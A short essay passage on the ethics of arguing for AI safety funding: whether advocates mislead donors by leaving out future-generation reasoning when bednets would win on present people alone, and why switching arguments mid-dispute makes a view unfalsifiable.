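Leaving future generations out of the case for AI safety can mislead people when the argument from present people and the argument from future generations recommend different things. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a donor who cares only about people now alive should buy bednets. An advocate who favours AI safety because of future generations, but tells this donor that the case doesn't depend on them, is hiding the reason for the recommendation. If AI safety also did more than bednets for people now alive, the advocate could leave future generations out without misleading the donor.

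It is also a mistake to fall back on a different argument in the middle of a dispute, as the Forum author warned in 2015. Supporters who appeal to the size of the future when a critic cuts the estimate of their chance of success by a factor of a thousand could do the same if the factor were a million, so no evidence could change their minds. They can avoid this by saying beforehand what would make them stop, as Yudkowsky did with his 1% threshold.
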